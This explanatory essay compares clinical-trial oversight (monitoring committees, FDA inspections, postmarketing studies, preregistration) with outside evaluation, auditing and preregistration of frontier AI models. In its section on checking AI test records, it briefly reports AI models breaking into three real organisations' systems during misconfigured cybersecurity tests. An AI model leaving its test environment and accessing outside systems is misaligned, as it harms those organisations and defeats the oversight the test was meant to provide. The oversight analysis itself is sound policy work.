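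Like the AI evaluators, a data monitoring committee has no power to stop anything. But when a committee advises a sponsor to stop, the sponsor knows that the regulator can later read the minutes. The AI evaluators depend mainly on publicity. Transluce also sends its full, unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disputes there without going through management.

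METR has already disagreed with a developer in public. Before its staff moved in, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

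Evaluators also need time to use their access. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

The biggest difference between a monitoring committee and embedded evaluators is that the committee sees results the sponsor does not, so the sponsor cannot adjust the trial to suit them. Embedded evaluators see, at best, what the developer already knows. They may catch a company that misdescribes its tests, but the company can still see a disappointing score and change the model or the test. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, which is a better match. To copy the monitoring committee, a developer would have to let outsiders hold a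 set of tests and withhold the scores from its staff until training had finished.

Amodei (2026) has since gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators become part of AI legislation. A law could let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators, which drug trial sponsors have never had to accept for their monitoring committees.

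## Inspections and enforcement of data integrity

Monitoring committees and blinded reviewers can work only with the records they receive. If a doctor invents a patient who has a heart attack, the committee will count the patient and the reviewers will judge the heart attack. Registration doesn't help either, because it lets readers check a trial's report against its plan, and invented data can follow the plan. Inspectors check the report against what happened by going to the hospital and looking for evidence that the patient existed.

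### The standard for an honest record

Good clinical practice is the international standard for conducting and recording trials. Doctors must follow the protocol, obtain patients' informed consent, report adverse events and keep records detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the trial. Regulators and drug companies agree on the text through the International Council for Harmonisation, which publishes it as guideline E6.

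The basic check is *source-data verification*, which means comparing the data a hospital sent to the sponsor with the original records. If the sponsor's database says that a patient on our heart pill had normal liver tests in March, the checker asks to see the laboratory's report. Sponsors employ monitors to do this during the trial, long before any government inspection.

Verifying every number is expensive, and many could not change a trial's conclusion. Under the Council's latest revision, E6(R3), adopted in January 2025, sponsors should decide in advance which data matter most to patients' safety and the reliability of the result, and concentrate their checks there. In our trial, monitors might verify every heart attack but only a sample of patients' weights. A new section on data governance covers matters such as who can alter an electronic record and whether the system keeps a history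 of the changes. The European Union began to apply the revision in July 2025, and the FDA published it as guidance that September.

### An FDA inspection, step by step

The FDA may inspect anyone who runs a trial for a drug application, but the law doesn't require it to. The fullest account of these inspections is *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 77% of the inspections GAO examined supported the review of a drug application, so the research had usually ended by the time the inspector arrived. Another 13% followed complaints or other reports of possible wrongdoing.

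An application can include hundreds of doctors, and the FDA generally inspects between three and five of them. Suppose a trial has 100 sites, five of which sent in invented data, and inspectors visit four sites at random. The probability that they visit at least one of the five is

$$P = 1-\frac{95\times94\times93\times92}{100\times99\times98\times97} \approx 0.19$$

If only one site had invented data, the probability would be 4%. The FDA therefore uses a tool that ranks sites by 23 signs of risk, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug seemed to work there, how many patients died or had severe adverse events, and whether anyone had complained. Staff then choose sites to inspect from the ranking.

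The inspector spends several days at the site, reading consent forms and patients' files, questioning staff and comparing doctors' notes with the data the sponsor received. Afterwards the inspector may give the doctor a Form 483, which lists apparent violations. The inspector also recommends one of three grades. "No action indicated" means there were no problems or only insignificant ones. "Voluntary action indicated" means any correction is left to the site. "Official action indicated" means the problems were serious enough for the FDA to act.

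Specialists at the FDA's drug centre decide the final grade for each inspection. From 2012 to 2020 they gave the most serious grade to 222 of 7,223 inspections (3%). Inspectors had recommended that grade 381 times, and the specialists lowered it in 223 of those cases.

FDA officials told GAO that there can be good reasons for this. A doctor may find a missing document after the inspector has left, or a vaguely worded protocol may allow something the inspector considered wrong. But the procedure also makes serious findings more work for inspectors. Of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed, who may not be typical, ten said they gathered extra evidence or had several discussions with reviewers to support the most serious grade. Four said they had less time to write the report, and some said the limit was five days instead of the usual 30.

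The FDA can respond to a serious violation by sending a warning letter, which it publishes, or by disqualifying the doctor from future trials of new drugs. Prosecutors can bring charges if the violation is also a crime. In one chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher pleaded guilty to fraud and criminally negligent homicide and received a 71-month sentence.

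The FDA rarely disqualifies researchers or their data. CenterWatch, a trade publication on clinical research, reports that between 2000 and 2005 the agency found serious problems at trial sites 348 times but disqualified only 26 researchers, and their data only twice. Disqualification is also of limited use against doctors who never planned to run another trial, and FDA officials told GAO that many doctors take part in only one.

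For patients, excluding the suspect data from the review is often the more important step. FDA reviewers can do this whatever grade the inspection received, and then check whether the drug still appears safe and effective. A preliminary FDA analysis found that reviewers recommended actions such as excluding data or asking for more information on 21% of the inspected applications for brand-name drugs between 2015 and 2019. The 3% figure therefore understates how often inspections affect a review.

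### About one site in a hundred

HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. It could not give an exact figure because the FDA had no complete list of trials. The FDA still has no complete list of the people and organisations that run trials. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that keeping one would be a poor use of resources, since one partial database already contains more than 350,000 doctors and other researchers. Drug factories do have to register, and there were about 4,800 of them in 2022.

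FDA inspections of drug research in people fell from 976 in fiscal year 2017 to 477 in 2021, mainly because of the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* gives more recent numbers, which cover inspections of the doctors and other researchers who run trials of any product the agency regulates.

| Fiscal year | Inspections graded | Most serious grade |
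|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 5 (0.9%) |
| 2021 | 437 | 5 (1.1%) |
| 2022 | 504 | 9 (1.8%) |
| 2023 | 681 | 9 (1.3%) |
| 2024 | 609 | 15 (2.5%) |

The share of inspections that found serious problems has risen, but the numbers are too small to infer much about why. The FDA also counts each inspection in the year it decides the grade, which may be later than the year of the visit.

The FDA inspects foreign trial sites less often than American ones. In a set of recent applications, about two-thirds of the doctors worked outside the United States, but roughly three-quarters of the FDA's inspections of doctors since 2012 were in the United States. If those applications are typical, an American doctor was about six times as likely to be inspected as a foreign one, and a company could reduce its chance of inspection by using foreign sites. FDA officials told GAO that American sites are more relevant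 to how a drug will work alongside American medical care, and that inspecting them makes better use of limited staff.

In 2023 the FDA had 102 inspectors who specialised in research, but its officials thought it needed about 220. On 1 April 2025 the US health department laid off about 3,500 FDA employees, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Drug Inspections Post–Workforce Reductions* (2025). Inspectors kept their jobs, but many of their support staff did not. An official told CBS News that front-line inspectors would have to spend significant time arranging their own travel (*FDA planning for fewer food and drug inspections due to layoffs*). RAPS reported that the drug centre, which chooses which trial sites to inspect and grades the inspections, also shrank during 2025.

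So far the cuts have not produced an obvious fall in the number of inspections. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports more than 1,000 research inspections of all kinds in fiscal 2024, and again in 2025 before the year was over. It also reports ten warning letters over research in 2025, all to individual researchers. But the number of inspections doesn't show whether inspectors had as much time at each site as before.

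### Invented patients in a safety trial

Telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek, shows how fabricated data can get past a sponsor's own checks. The FDA was worried about liver damage and asked the maker, Aventis, for more evidence of safety. Aventis responded with Study 3014, which enrolled about 24,000 patients and compared Ketek with an established antibiotic.

A doctor in Alabama enrolled more than 400 patients in an Aventis drug trial, more than anyone else, and had invented many of them. An employee of the contract research organisation that Aventis had hired to monitor the sites later told Congress that she had seen signs of fraud at the doctor's site and had passed on her concerns. Aventis investigated, concluded there had been no fraud and sent the trial results to the FDA in 2002. FDA inspectors then visited the site and found the fabrication. The doctor went to prison, and inspectors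 found serious problems at other sites too.

Fabricated patients make a safety trial look larger, and they make the drug look safer because their records show no liver damage unless someone fabricates that too. Monitoring should have caught them, and it partly did, since a monitor noticed that something was wrong. But the company seeking the drug's approval decided what to do next.

The inspectors' work also had less effect than it might have. In January 2003, the FDA presented Study 3014 to its outside advisers without telling them about the problems, because it was still investigating. It approved Ketek in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence, including reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

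### Falsified heart tracings at GVK Biosciences

In Europe, an inspection of one contractor led regulators to suspend hundreds of medicines. GVK Biosciences ran studies in Hyderabad, India, for companies that make generic drugs. These companies don't have to repeat the large trials of the original drug. They give both versions to a small number of volunteers to show that the drug enters the blood at the same rate and to the same extent, which is called *bioequivalence*.

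French inspectors visiting GVK in 2014 found that staff had falsified volunteers' electrocardiograms, or heart tracings. The EMA concluded that the falsification had gone on for at least five years. It reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on studies from the site and found that about 300 had enough supporting data from elsewhere. In January 2015 it recommended suspending the remaining 700 or so, and the European Commission made the suspensions binding across the EU that summer. Countries could delay suspending medicines that patients urgently needed.

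The EMA had no evidence that any of these medicines was harmful or ineffective. The heart tracings checked the volunteers' health and did not measure how much drug was in their blood. GVK objected that the tracings had no bearing on the results, and the Indian government postponed trade talks with the EU in protest. But the EMA reasoned that if many employees had falsified one kind of record for years, it could not trust the other records. Its decision made the drug companies produce new evidence without inspectors having to prove that each blood test was false.

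American inspectors have less power over studies like GVK's. According to GAO, the FDA's rules for most bioequivalence studies of generic drugs do not specifically require researchers to follow their protocol or keep study records. If researchers do neither, an inspector usually can't cite a violation, and the FDA can't disqualify them from future studies, although it can still consider the problem when it reviews the drug. The agency has planned to change these rules since 2020, but by the time of GAO's report it had postponed the draft five times.

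### What doctors learn about failed inspections

Doctors may go on reading an article that includes fraudulent data even after the FDA has found the fraud and discarded the data. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Seife (2015) found 57 published trials in which at least one site had received the most serious inspection grade and a specific violation could be linked to the trial. In 22 of them the FDA had cited researchers for falsifying data or submitting false information, and in 42 for breaking the protocol.

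The 57 trials had produced 78 journal articles, and only three mentioned the problems. In 59 of the 78 cases, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the omissions. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

In RECORD 4, a trial of the anti-clotting drug rivaroxaban (unrelated to GSK's RECORD), the FDA gave its most serious inspection grade to eight of the 16 sites it inspected. Inspectors found evidence of falsification and discarded medical records, and the FDA judged the entire study unreliable. The article about the trial did not mention this.

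In a large trial of another anti-clotting drug, apixaban, a Chinese site had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's data, the drug's effect on deaths was no longer statistically significant. When FDA staff also removed 23 other suspect Chinese sites, the effect became significant again. The drug may well save lives, but doctors who read the journals could not tell that the evidence for this depended on which sites were included.

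Seife's sample cannot show how often papers leave out such violations. FDA documents mentioned about 600 affected trials, but the agency had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101, and not all of those had been published. He excluded two other telithromycin trials, among others, because he could not tie the violations to them. Some authors may also have dropped the bad data without saying so, which would make their results sounder than the count suggests.

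The FDA withholds the identity of affected trials, which it considers confidential commercial information, and does not usually alert journals. Seife proposed that the agency mark serious inspection findings on ClinicalTrials.gov and that journals require authors to disclose them. A reader could then see the plan, the results and any serious inspection finding in the same place.

### Who checks the records of AI tests

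No government body routinely inspects AI developers' test records the way the FDA inspects trial sites. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. When developers let outsiders see more, they do so under individual contracts and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

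A test can also run differently from its description without anyone lying. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Someone with only the test plan and the scores would not have known that the models had left the intended test environment. Incorrect settings can also distort a score, as happened with the health-related results OpenAI corrected after releasing Astra.

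Source-data verification would be fairly easy to adapt to AI evaluations. An inspector could choose a few scores from a model report and ask for the transcripts, the settings, the exact version of the model and any runs the developer left out. Network logs would show whether the model had accessed outside systems. These inspections should be cheaper than inspecting a hospital, because computers can record most of the evidence automatically.

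But the developer controls those computers. Some FDA inspectors told GAO that when they review a trial remotely, the site has time to edit its documents or create new ones before sending them. An inspector of AI evaluations who relied on files chosen by the developer would have the same problem. Copying the logs directly from the testing system would be safer, as would having the system send them during the test to storage that the developer can't alter.

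Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information and rely less on what the company told them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several members of the team work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

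The European Commission has the strongest new official powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market, much as it suspended the medicines that relied on GVK's studies. A new evaluation could show that a model is more dangerous than its developer reported, but the Commission would need the original records to find out whether the developer's test was weak, misconfigured or misreported.

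The United States is further behind. Illinois has passed an audit law, but the audits do not start until 2028. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If FDA inspectors find invented data, the agency can exclude the data when deciding whether to approve a drug, but an auditor under the accord has no approval to withhold.

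## Studies promised after approval and what became of them

The FDA has the most power over a company just before it approves a drug, because the company can't sell the drug until then. But the agency often approves drugs while important questions are open, on condition that the company answers them later. Our heart pill, for example, could go on sale before anyone had tested it in children or watched for harms that take years to appear. A *postmarketing study* is a study that a company must do, or has agreed to do, after approval.

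### Requirements, commitments and accelerated approval

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which are studies that a law or regulation obliges a company to do, from commitments, which are studies the company has agreed to in writing although no law compels them. The 2007 law that made results reporting compulsory also allowed the FDA to require studies of a drug's safety and to fine companies that failed to do them.

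The agency can also require studies in children, or studies to confirm a benefit that earlier trials only suggested. The second kind follows *accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company may sell such a drug after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If our heart pill qualified, its maker could start selling it after showing that it lowered cholesterol, but would later have to show that it prevented heart attacks.

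Most drugs approved this way treat cancer. Their makers usually show that tumours shrank or that patients went longer before their cancer grew (progression-free survival). Neither result means that patients will live longer or feel better.

### Studies imposed in 2009 and 2010

*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up 614 studies from 2009 and 2010. Drug Topics' *Post-Approval Studies Aren't Being Conducted* gives most of the breakdown of their status after five to six years.

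| Status | Share of the 614 studies |
|---|---|
| Completed | 54% |
| Under way and on schedule | 16% |
| Behind schedule | 9% |
| No patients enrolled, but not yet due to start | 5% |
| Company released from its obligation | 15% |

Woloshin and colleagues added the last two rows and reported that 20% of the studies had not started. The FDA objected that some of these studies might have started and then ended, as Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. The agency releases a company from a study that is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful, and it can do so before or after the first patient joins. So these figures can't show how many promised studies never started.

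Releasing a company from a required study can also leave a useful question unanswered. The FDA had required a study of whether the psoriasis drug Stelara was safe for women who were breastfeeding, which matters because many women with psoriasis are of childbearing age. The agency then released the company from the requirement without publishing its reasons.

Other studies start but can't find enough patients. More than six years after the FDA approved the multiple sclerosis drug Gilenya, its maker still hadn't finished a required study of a lower dose because it had trouble recruiting patients. This is a common problem with drugs already on sale. Patients who want the drug can get it from their own doctor, so they have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else.

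The FDA replied to Woloshin and colleagues that 88% of all postmarketing requirements were on schedule in 2015. This is consistent with the finding that only 54% of the older studies were complete, because the FDA's figure included newer studies, and a study with a distant deadline can be on schedule without having enrolled anyone.

### The FDA's latest figures

The FDA's report for the year to September 2024, published in April 2026, has the same problem. Of 1,636 open requirements, 1,147 (70%) were on schedule. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes these 1,147 as submitted on time, but companies had submitted final reports for only 185 of them. Another 616 had not begun because they were not yet due to start.

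How often studies ran late depended on why the FDA had required them.

| Reason for the study | Open requirements | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| To test the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| To investigate a serious risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| To confirm a benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| To test in people a drug approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is not much of an achievement, because these studies can stay "pending" indefinitely without being late. Researchers can do them only in an emergency, such as an outbreak of the disease the drug treats.

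Of the 316 study requirements the FDA imposed in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) by September 2024. The FDA had released companies from another 64 (20%), and 75 (24%) were behind schedule. Most of the rest were under way or awaiting the FDA's decision on a final report. The FDA states that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled, but in its table the share fulfilled does not exceed 40% for any year since 2018.

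Companies did better with studies that no law required. They had fulfilled 69 of the 100 commitments they made in 2018. This may be because companies volunteer for easier studies, while the FDA uses its legal powers for those that are slow, expensive or unwelcome.

A study also counts as late if it misses its original schedule, even if the FDA has since accepted the company's reasons, so a late study doesn't always mean the company was negligent. (Studies in children are an exception, because an official extension resets the deadline.) But companies also failed to send 101 of the 750 progress reports due that year, and a report costs far less than a trial.

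The FDA has rarely punished companies over unfinished postmarketing studies, just as it has rarely punished anyone over missing results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Mezher reports that by September 2017 the agency had never fined a company for failing to do a required postmarketing study. A search of its warning letters since 2012 found one on the subject, sent to Merck about a study of its diabetes drugs.

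### What the confirmatory trials of cancer drugs confirmed

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) measured lateness against the deadlines that companies had agreed with the FDA. The median deadline was three and a half years after approval. Of 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Companies had fulfilled their obligation for 27 of these, typically about a year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the drug's approval in three other cases. The remaining 24 trials were still incomplete, typically almost two years after the deadline. Trials of cancer drugs were late less often (39 of 84) than trials of other drugs (15 of 16).

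A trial can also finish on time without establishing whether the drug benefits patients. In 2018, the FDA argued that accelerated approval was working because later trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for 55% of the cancer drugs. Gyawali (2019), in *Only 1 in 5 Cancer Drugs Receiving FDA Accelerated Approval*, replied that most of those trials had confirmed only another effect on a surrogate. He and his colleagues had examined 93 indications (diseases or patient groups for which a drug is approved). Maestro Database's *Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2019) reports that patients lived longer in the confirmatory trials for 19 of them. For 20 others, the trials showed an improvement in a different surrogate from the one used for approval, and for another 19, in the same surrogate.

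A drug can be worth taking if it makes patients feel better without extending their lives, so *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) counted improvements in quality of life as well as survival. The study followed 46 indications approved between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. Twenty showed a benefit, 19 did not, and seven still had no results.

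The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, which removes the condition that the company prove a benefit. At least nine of those conversions must therefore have been for drugs not shown to help patients live longer or better. Some of these drugs may help, since a longer or larger trial might find a benefit the first one missed. But the FDA gives up much of its power to demand that trial when it converts the approval, as Cliff points out in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

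A long wait for regular approval may suggest that a drug has a smaller benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers 166 cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2022. The median time to regular approval was 3.1 years, and the drugs with the greatest benefits tended to receive it soonest.

### When the trial finishes and the drug fails

Accelerated approval is supposed to end if the confirmatory trial fails. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, found 16 cancer indications whose confirmatory trials had failed, and two more that companies withdrew without completing the trial. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of the 18. The FDA had revoked one, bevacizumab for breast cancer, against the manufacturer's wishes. The other six were still on the drugs'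 labels.

One of those six was bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In its confirmatory trial, the drug delayed the growth of the cancer but did not improve survival or quality of life. The FDA gave it regular approval because of the delay, in effect accepting a different endpoint after the planned one had failed.

Withdrawing an approval doesn't always change what doctors do. In May 2021, a leading set of American treatment guidelines still recommended bevacizumab for breast cancer, even though the FDA had revoked its approval for that use. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses those guidelines when deciding which treatments to pay for.

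### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it after a trial with 463 women, in which women on the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

The second trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries, and *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports its results. Of the babies whose mothers took Makena, 5.4% had one of the serious problems that the trial counted, compared with 5.2% of those whose mothers took a placebo. The drug also failed on the surrogate endpoint that had won it approval, birth before 37 weeks, which occurred in 23.1% of the women taking Makena and 21.9% of those on placebo.

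| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| 2016 | Expected completion of the confirmatory trial |
| 2019 | The trial fails, and the FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the manufacturer asks for a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold the hearing |
| October 2022 | At the hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
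| March 2023 | The manufacturer offers to withdraw the drug gradually |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval with immediate effect |

Makena was on the market for twelve years, more than three of them after the trial had failed. The manufacturer argued, perhaps weakly, that the drug still helped women at the highest risk. It cited a pooled analysis in *The Lancet* that found fewer births before 34 weeks in high-risk pregnancies. According to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, the agency found that differences between the women in the two trials could not explain the conflicting results, and that the drug had not been shown to work at any level of risk.

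### Why it is hard to withdraw a drug

A company has a strong reason to finish its trials before approval, because delay costs it money, but after approval it earns money for as long as questions about the drug stay open. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar, told Craven that Makena's manufacturer had gained time to sell the drug and perhaps use up its stock by putting off a decision.

The company is also entitled to a hearing, and the FDA has to prepare a case that can withstand a lawsuit. The Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) shows that Makena's manufacturer requested a hearing nine days after the agency proposed withdrawal, but the hearing did not take place for another two years.

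Withdrawing Makena also left women at risk of premature birth without an approved drug, since no other had been approved to prevent it. Patients who have done well on a drug, and their doctors, may still believe it works after a trial shows no benefit on average. In April 2021, the FDA's cancer advisers considered six indications that had failed their confirmatory trials and voted to keep four until another trial was finished.

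### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This should help recruitment, since patients can join before the drug is on general sale. It also lets the FDA insist on progress while the company still needs its approval. Companies must now report on the trials every six months, and the law sets out a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

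Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale, told Craven that these changes make delays like those over Makena less likely. Aaron was more doubtful, saying that the faster procedure was still quite lengthy and that nothing in the law would stop the FDA from approving another drug on weak evidence because patients had no alternative.

It is too early to say who is right. Companies typically have three and a half years to finish a confirmatory trial, so many of the trials for drugs approved under the new law have only recently come due. By the FDA's count, 17% of open trials were behind schedule in September 2024. That figure is not directly comparable with the 54% that Deshmukh and colleagues found, because they counted only trials that were finished or due, while the FDA's figure includes trials with years still to run.

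Withdrawals have become faster, but this seems to have begun before the reform. Liu and colleagues report that, among drugs approved by 2017, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Companies also withdrew several failed cancer indications in 2021, more than a year before Congress passed the reform.

### The case for letting companies answer later

Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. Suppose our heart pill prevents three heart attacks per hundred patients over three years, as its large trial suggested. If a million people took it during the three years of the trial, they would have 30,000 fewer heart attacks.

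In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, and that this early access gave them 76,164 extra years of life in total. But three of the 90 indications, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients received drugs for indications that had not been shown to extend survival, and 17% received drugs for indications that were later withdrawn.

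The extra cost to Medicare was about $20 billion, or $263,000 per year of life gained. These estimates depend on a model of how long patients would have lived on other treatments, and they count only survival, not quality of life. Early access has clearly helped some patients a great deal, but the benefits were uneven, which the average doesn't show.

Some questions also can't be answered until a drug is in wide use. Woloshin told Reuters Health, in an interview carried by The Rheumatologist, that some side effects may not emerge until a drug is on the market. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients, and requiring a trial that large before every approval would keep many useful drugs from patients for years. The case for deferring studies until after approval is therefore strongest for rare and slow harms. It is weaker for whether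 a drug works, which a trial can usually establish before approval if someone is willing to pay for it and wait.

### AI models released before their reports

AI developers have also released products first and reported on their safety later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. Google said the March version was experimental. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later. It had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published in August.

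A developer that publishes a report late may still have finished testing before release and taken a few more weeks to write up the results. But until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether it did, and people are already using the model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and that it needed more detailed study to decide. In the meantime it applied the stricter safeguards that a dangerous model would require. Accelerated approval, by contrast, lets a drug company sell its product as if the benefit were real until a trial shows otherwise. A developer in Anthropic's position has a commercial reason to finish the study, because a reassuring result might let it relax the safeguards.

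Rules on timing have become stricter. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers should get a safety report to regulators by the time a model goes on the market, although regulators can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if the developer sends an interim version. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results but sets no deadline.

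Even a short delay matters more for AI than for drugs because developers replace their models so quickly. A drug is still the same after ten years on sale, so a late trial can still guide its use. Anthropic, however, followed Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, so even a one-year study of Opus 4 would have described a model Anthropic had already replaced twice. The models tested in the main biology uplift trial of 2025 had also been replaced by the time its results appeared.

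Such a study can still be useful. Some people keep using old models, and a model cannot be recalled once its developer has let the public download it. If an old model turns out to be dangerous, a more capable successor probably is too, unless its safeguards are better. But a reassuring result about the old model is weak evidence that the new one is safe, so a developer that relies on late studies would have to repeat them for each major release.

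## Proposals to preregister dangerous capability evaluations

A developer that finishes testing before release can still decide what the results mean after seeing them. It can report whichever elicitation method gave the most convenient score, leave a test out, or conclude that it had set a threshold too low. Medicine used trial registration to limit similar choices, and since 2024 several groups have proposed something like it for AI. Both are forms of preregistration, in which researchers file a dated record of a study's plan, analysis and decision rule with a third party before they see any results, so that others can later compare the report with the plan.

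### Four versions of the idea

The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described its own preregistration practice in 2024. McCaslin and colleagues included preregistration in STREAM, their 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed a secure register for uplift studies. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a step-by-step procedure for evaluating any kind of AI system.

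| Proposal | What the plan contains | Who receives it | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Risk model, tasks, scoring, analysis, expected headline claims | Its own research directors and outside advisers | Before it sets up access to the model | Those reviewers; it mentions no public register |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Results that would change the conclusion about risk | The public or a credible third party | Before testing | Everyone, or only the third party |
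| Vaccaro and colleagues | The design of an uplift study | A government AI institute | Before data collection | Genuine auditors |
| Carro and colleagues | Goals, methods, analysis and project plan | A time-stamped repository | Before data collection | The public or selected outsiders |

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (Paskov, Byun and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, contains a fifth, less detailed proposal. It recommends preregistration as a gold standard in evaluation design. According to Carro and colleagues, whose team includes Paskov, neither that document nor the earlier proposals explain in much detail how to preregister an evaluation.

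### What the plan settles in advance

The AI Security Institute writes much of its report before it receives the model. Its staff document the risk they are investigating, the tasks, the human or AI scores they will use for comparison, how they will score and analyse the answers, and the headline claims they expect to make. Directors and advisers review this, and the Institute approves the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model for testing.

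Drafting the claims early forces a team to think about what evidence would support them. If the report may say that a model gives novices little help, the team has to ask which tests could show that. But drafting a claim does not commit the team to a particular score. In 2024 the Institute described a long-term goal of matching each danger threshold with a set of tests and defining in advance which results would put a model above the threshold.

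McCaslin and colleagues focus on that missing decision rule. If no result could have changed a conclusion, the conclusion does not depend on the tests. Their standard gives a developer partial credit for stating what results, or other evidence, would have significantly changed its conclusion about a model's risk. For example, a developer that says low scores on some easy tests show its model is safe must also say what combination of results would have shown the opposite.

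For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the rule allows full credit for a developer that admits it registered nothing. This fits the aim of McCaslin and colleagues, who set out to write a standard for honest reporting, but it only indirectly pressures developers to register their plans.

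Their model answer shows how precise a decision rule can be. An imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, that it will move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological tests.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
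- Attackers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the strictest safeguards.

Under this rule, a model could beat experts on every test and turn novices into competent virologists, yet meet only two of the five conditions. An outsider who read the rule before testing could point out this obvious weakness in time for the developer to fix it. If the developer had relied on its overall judgement instead, outsiders would have had no rule to criticise.

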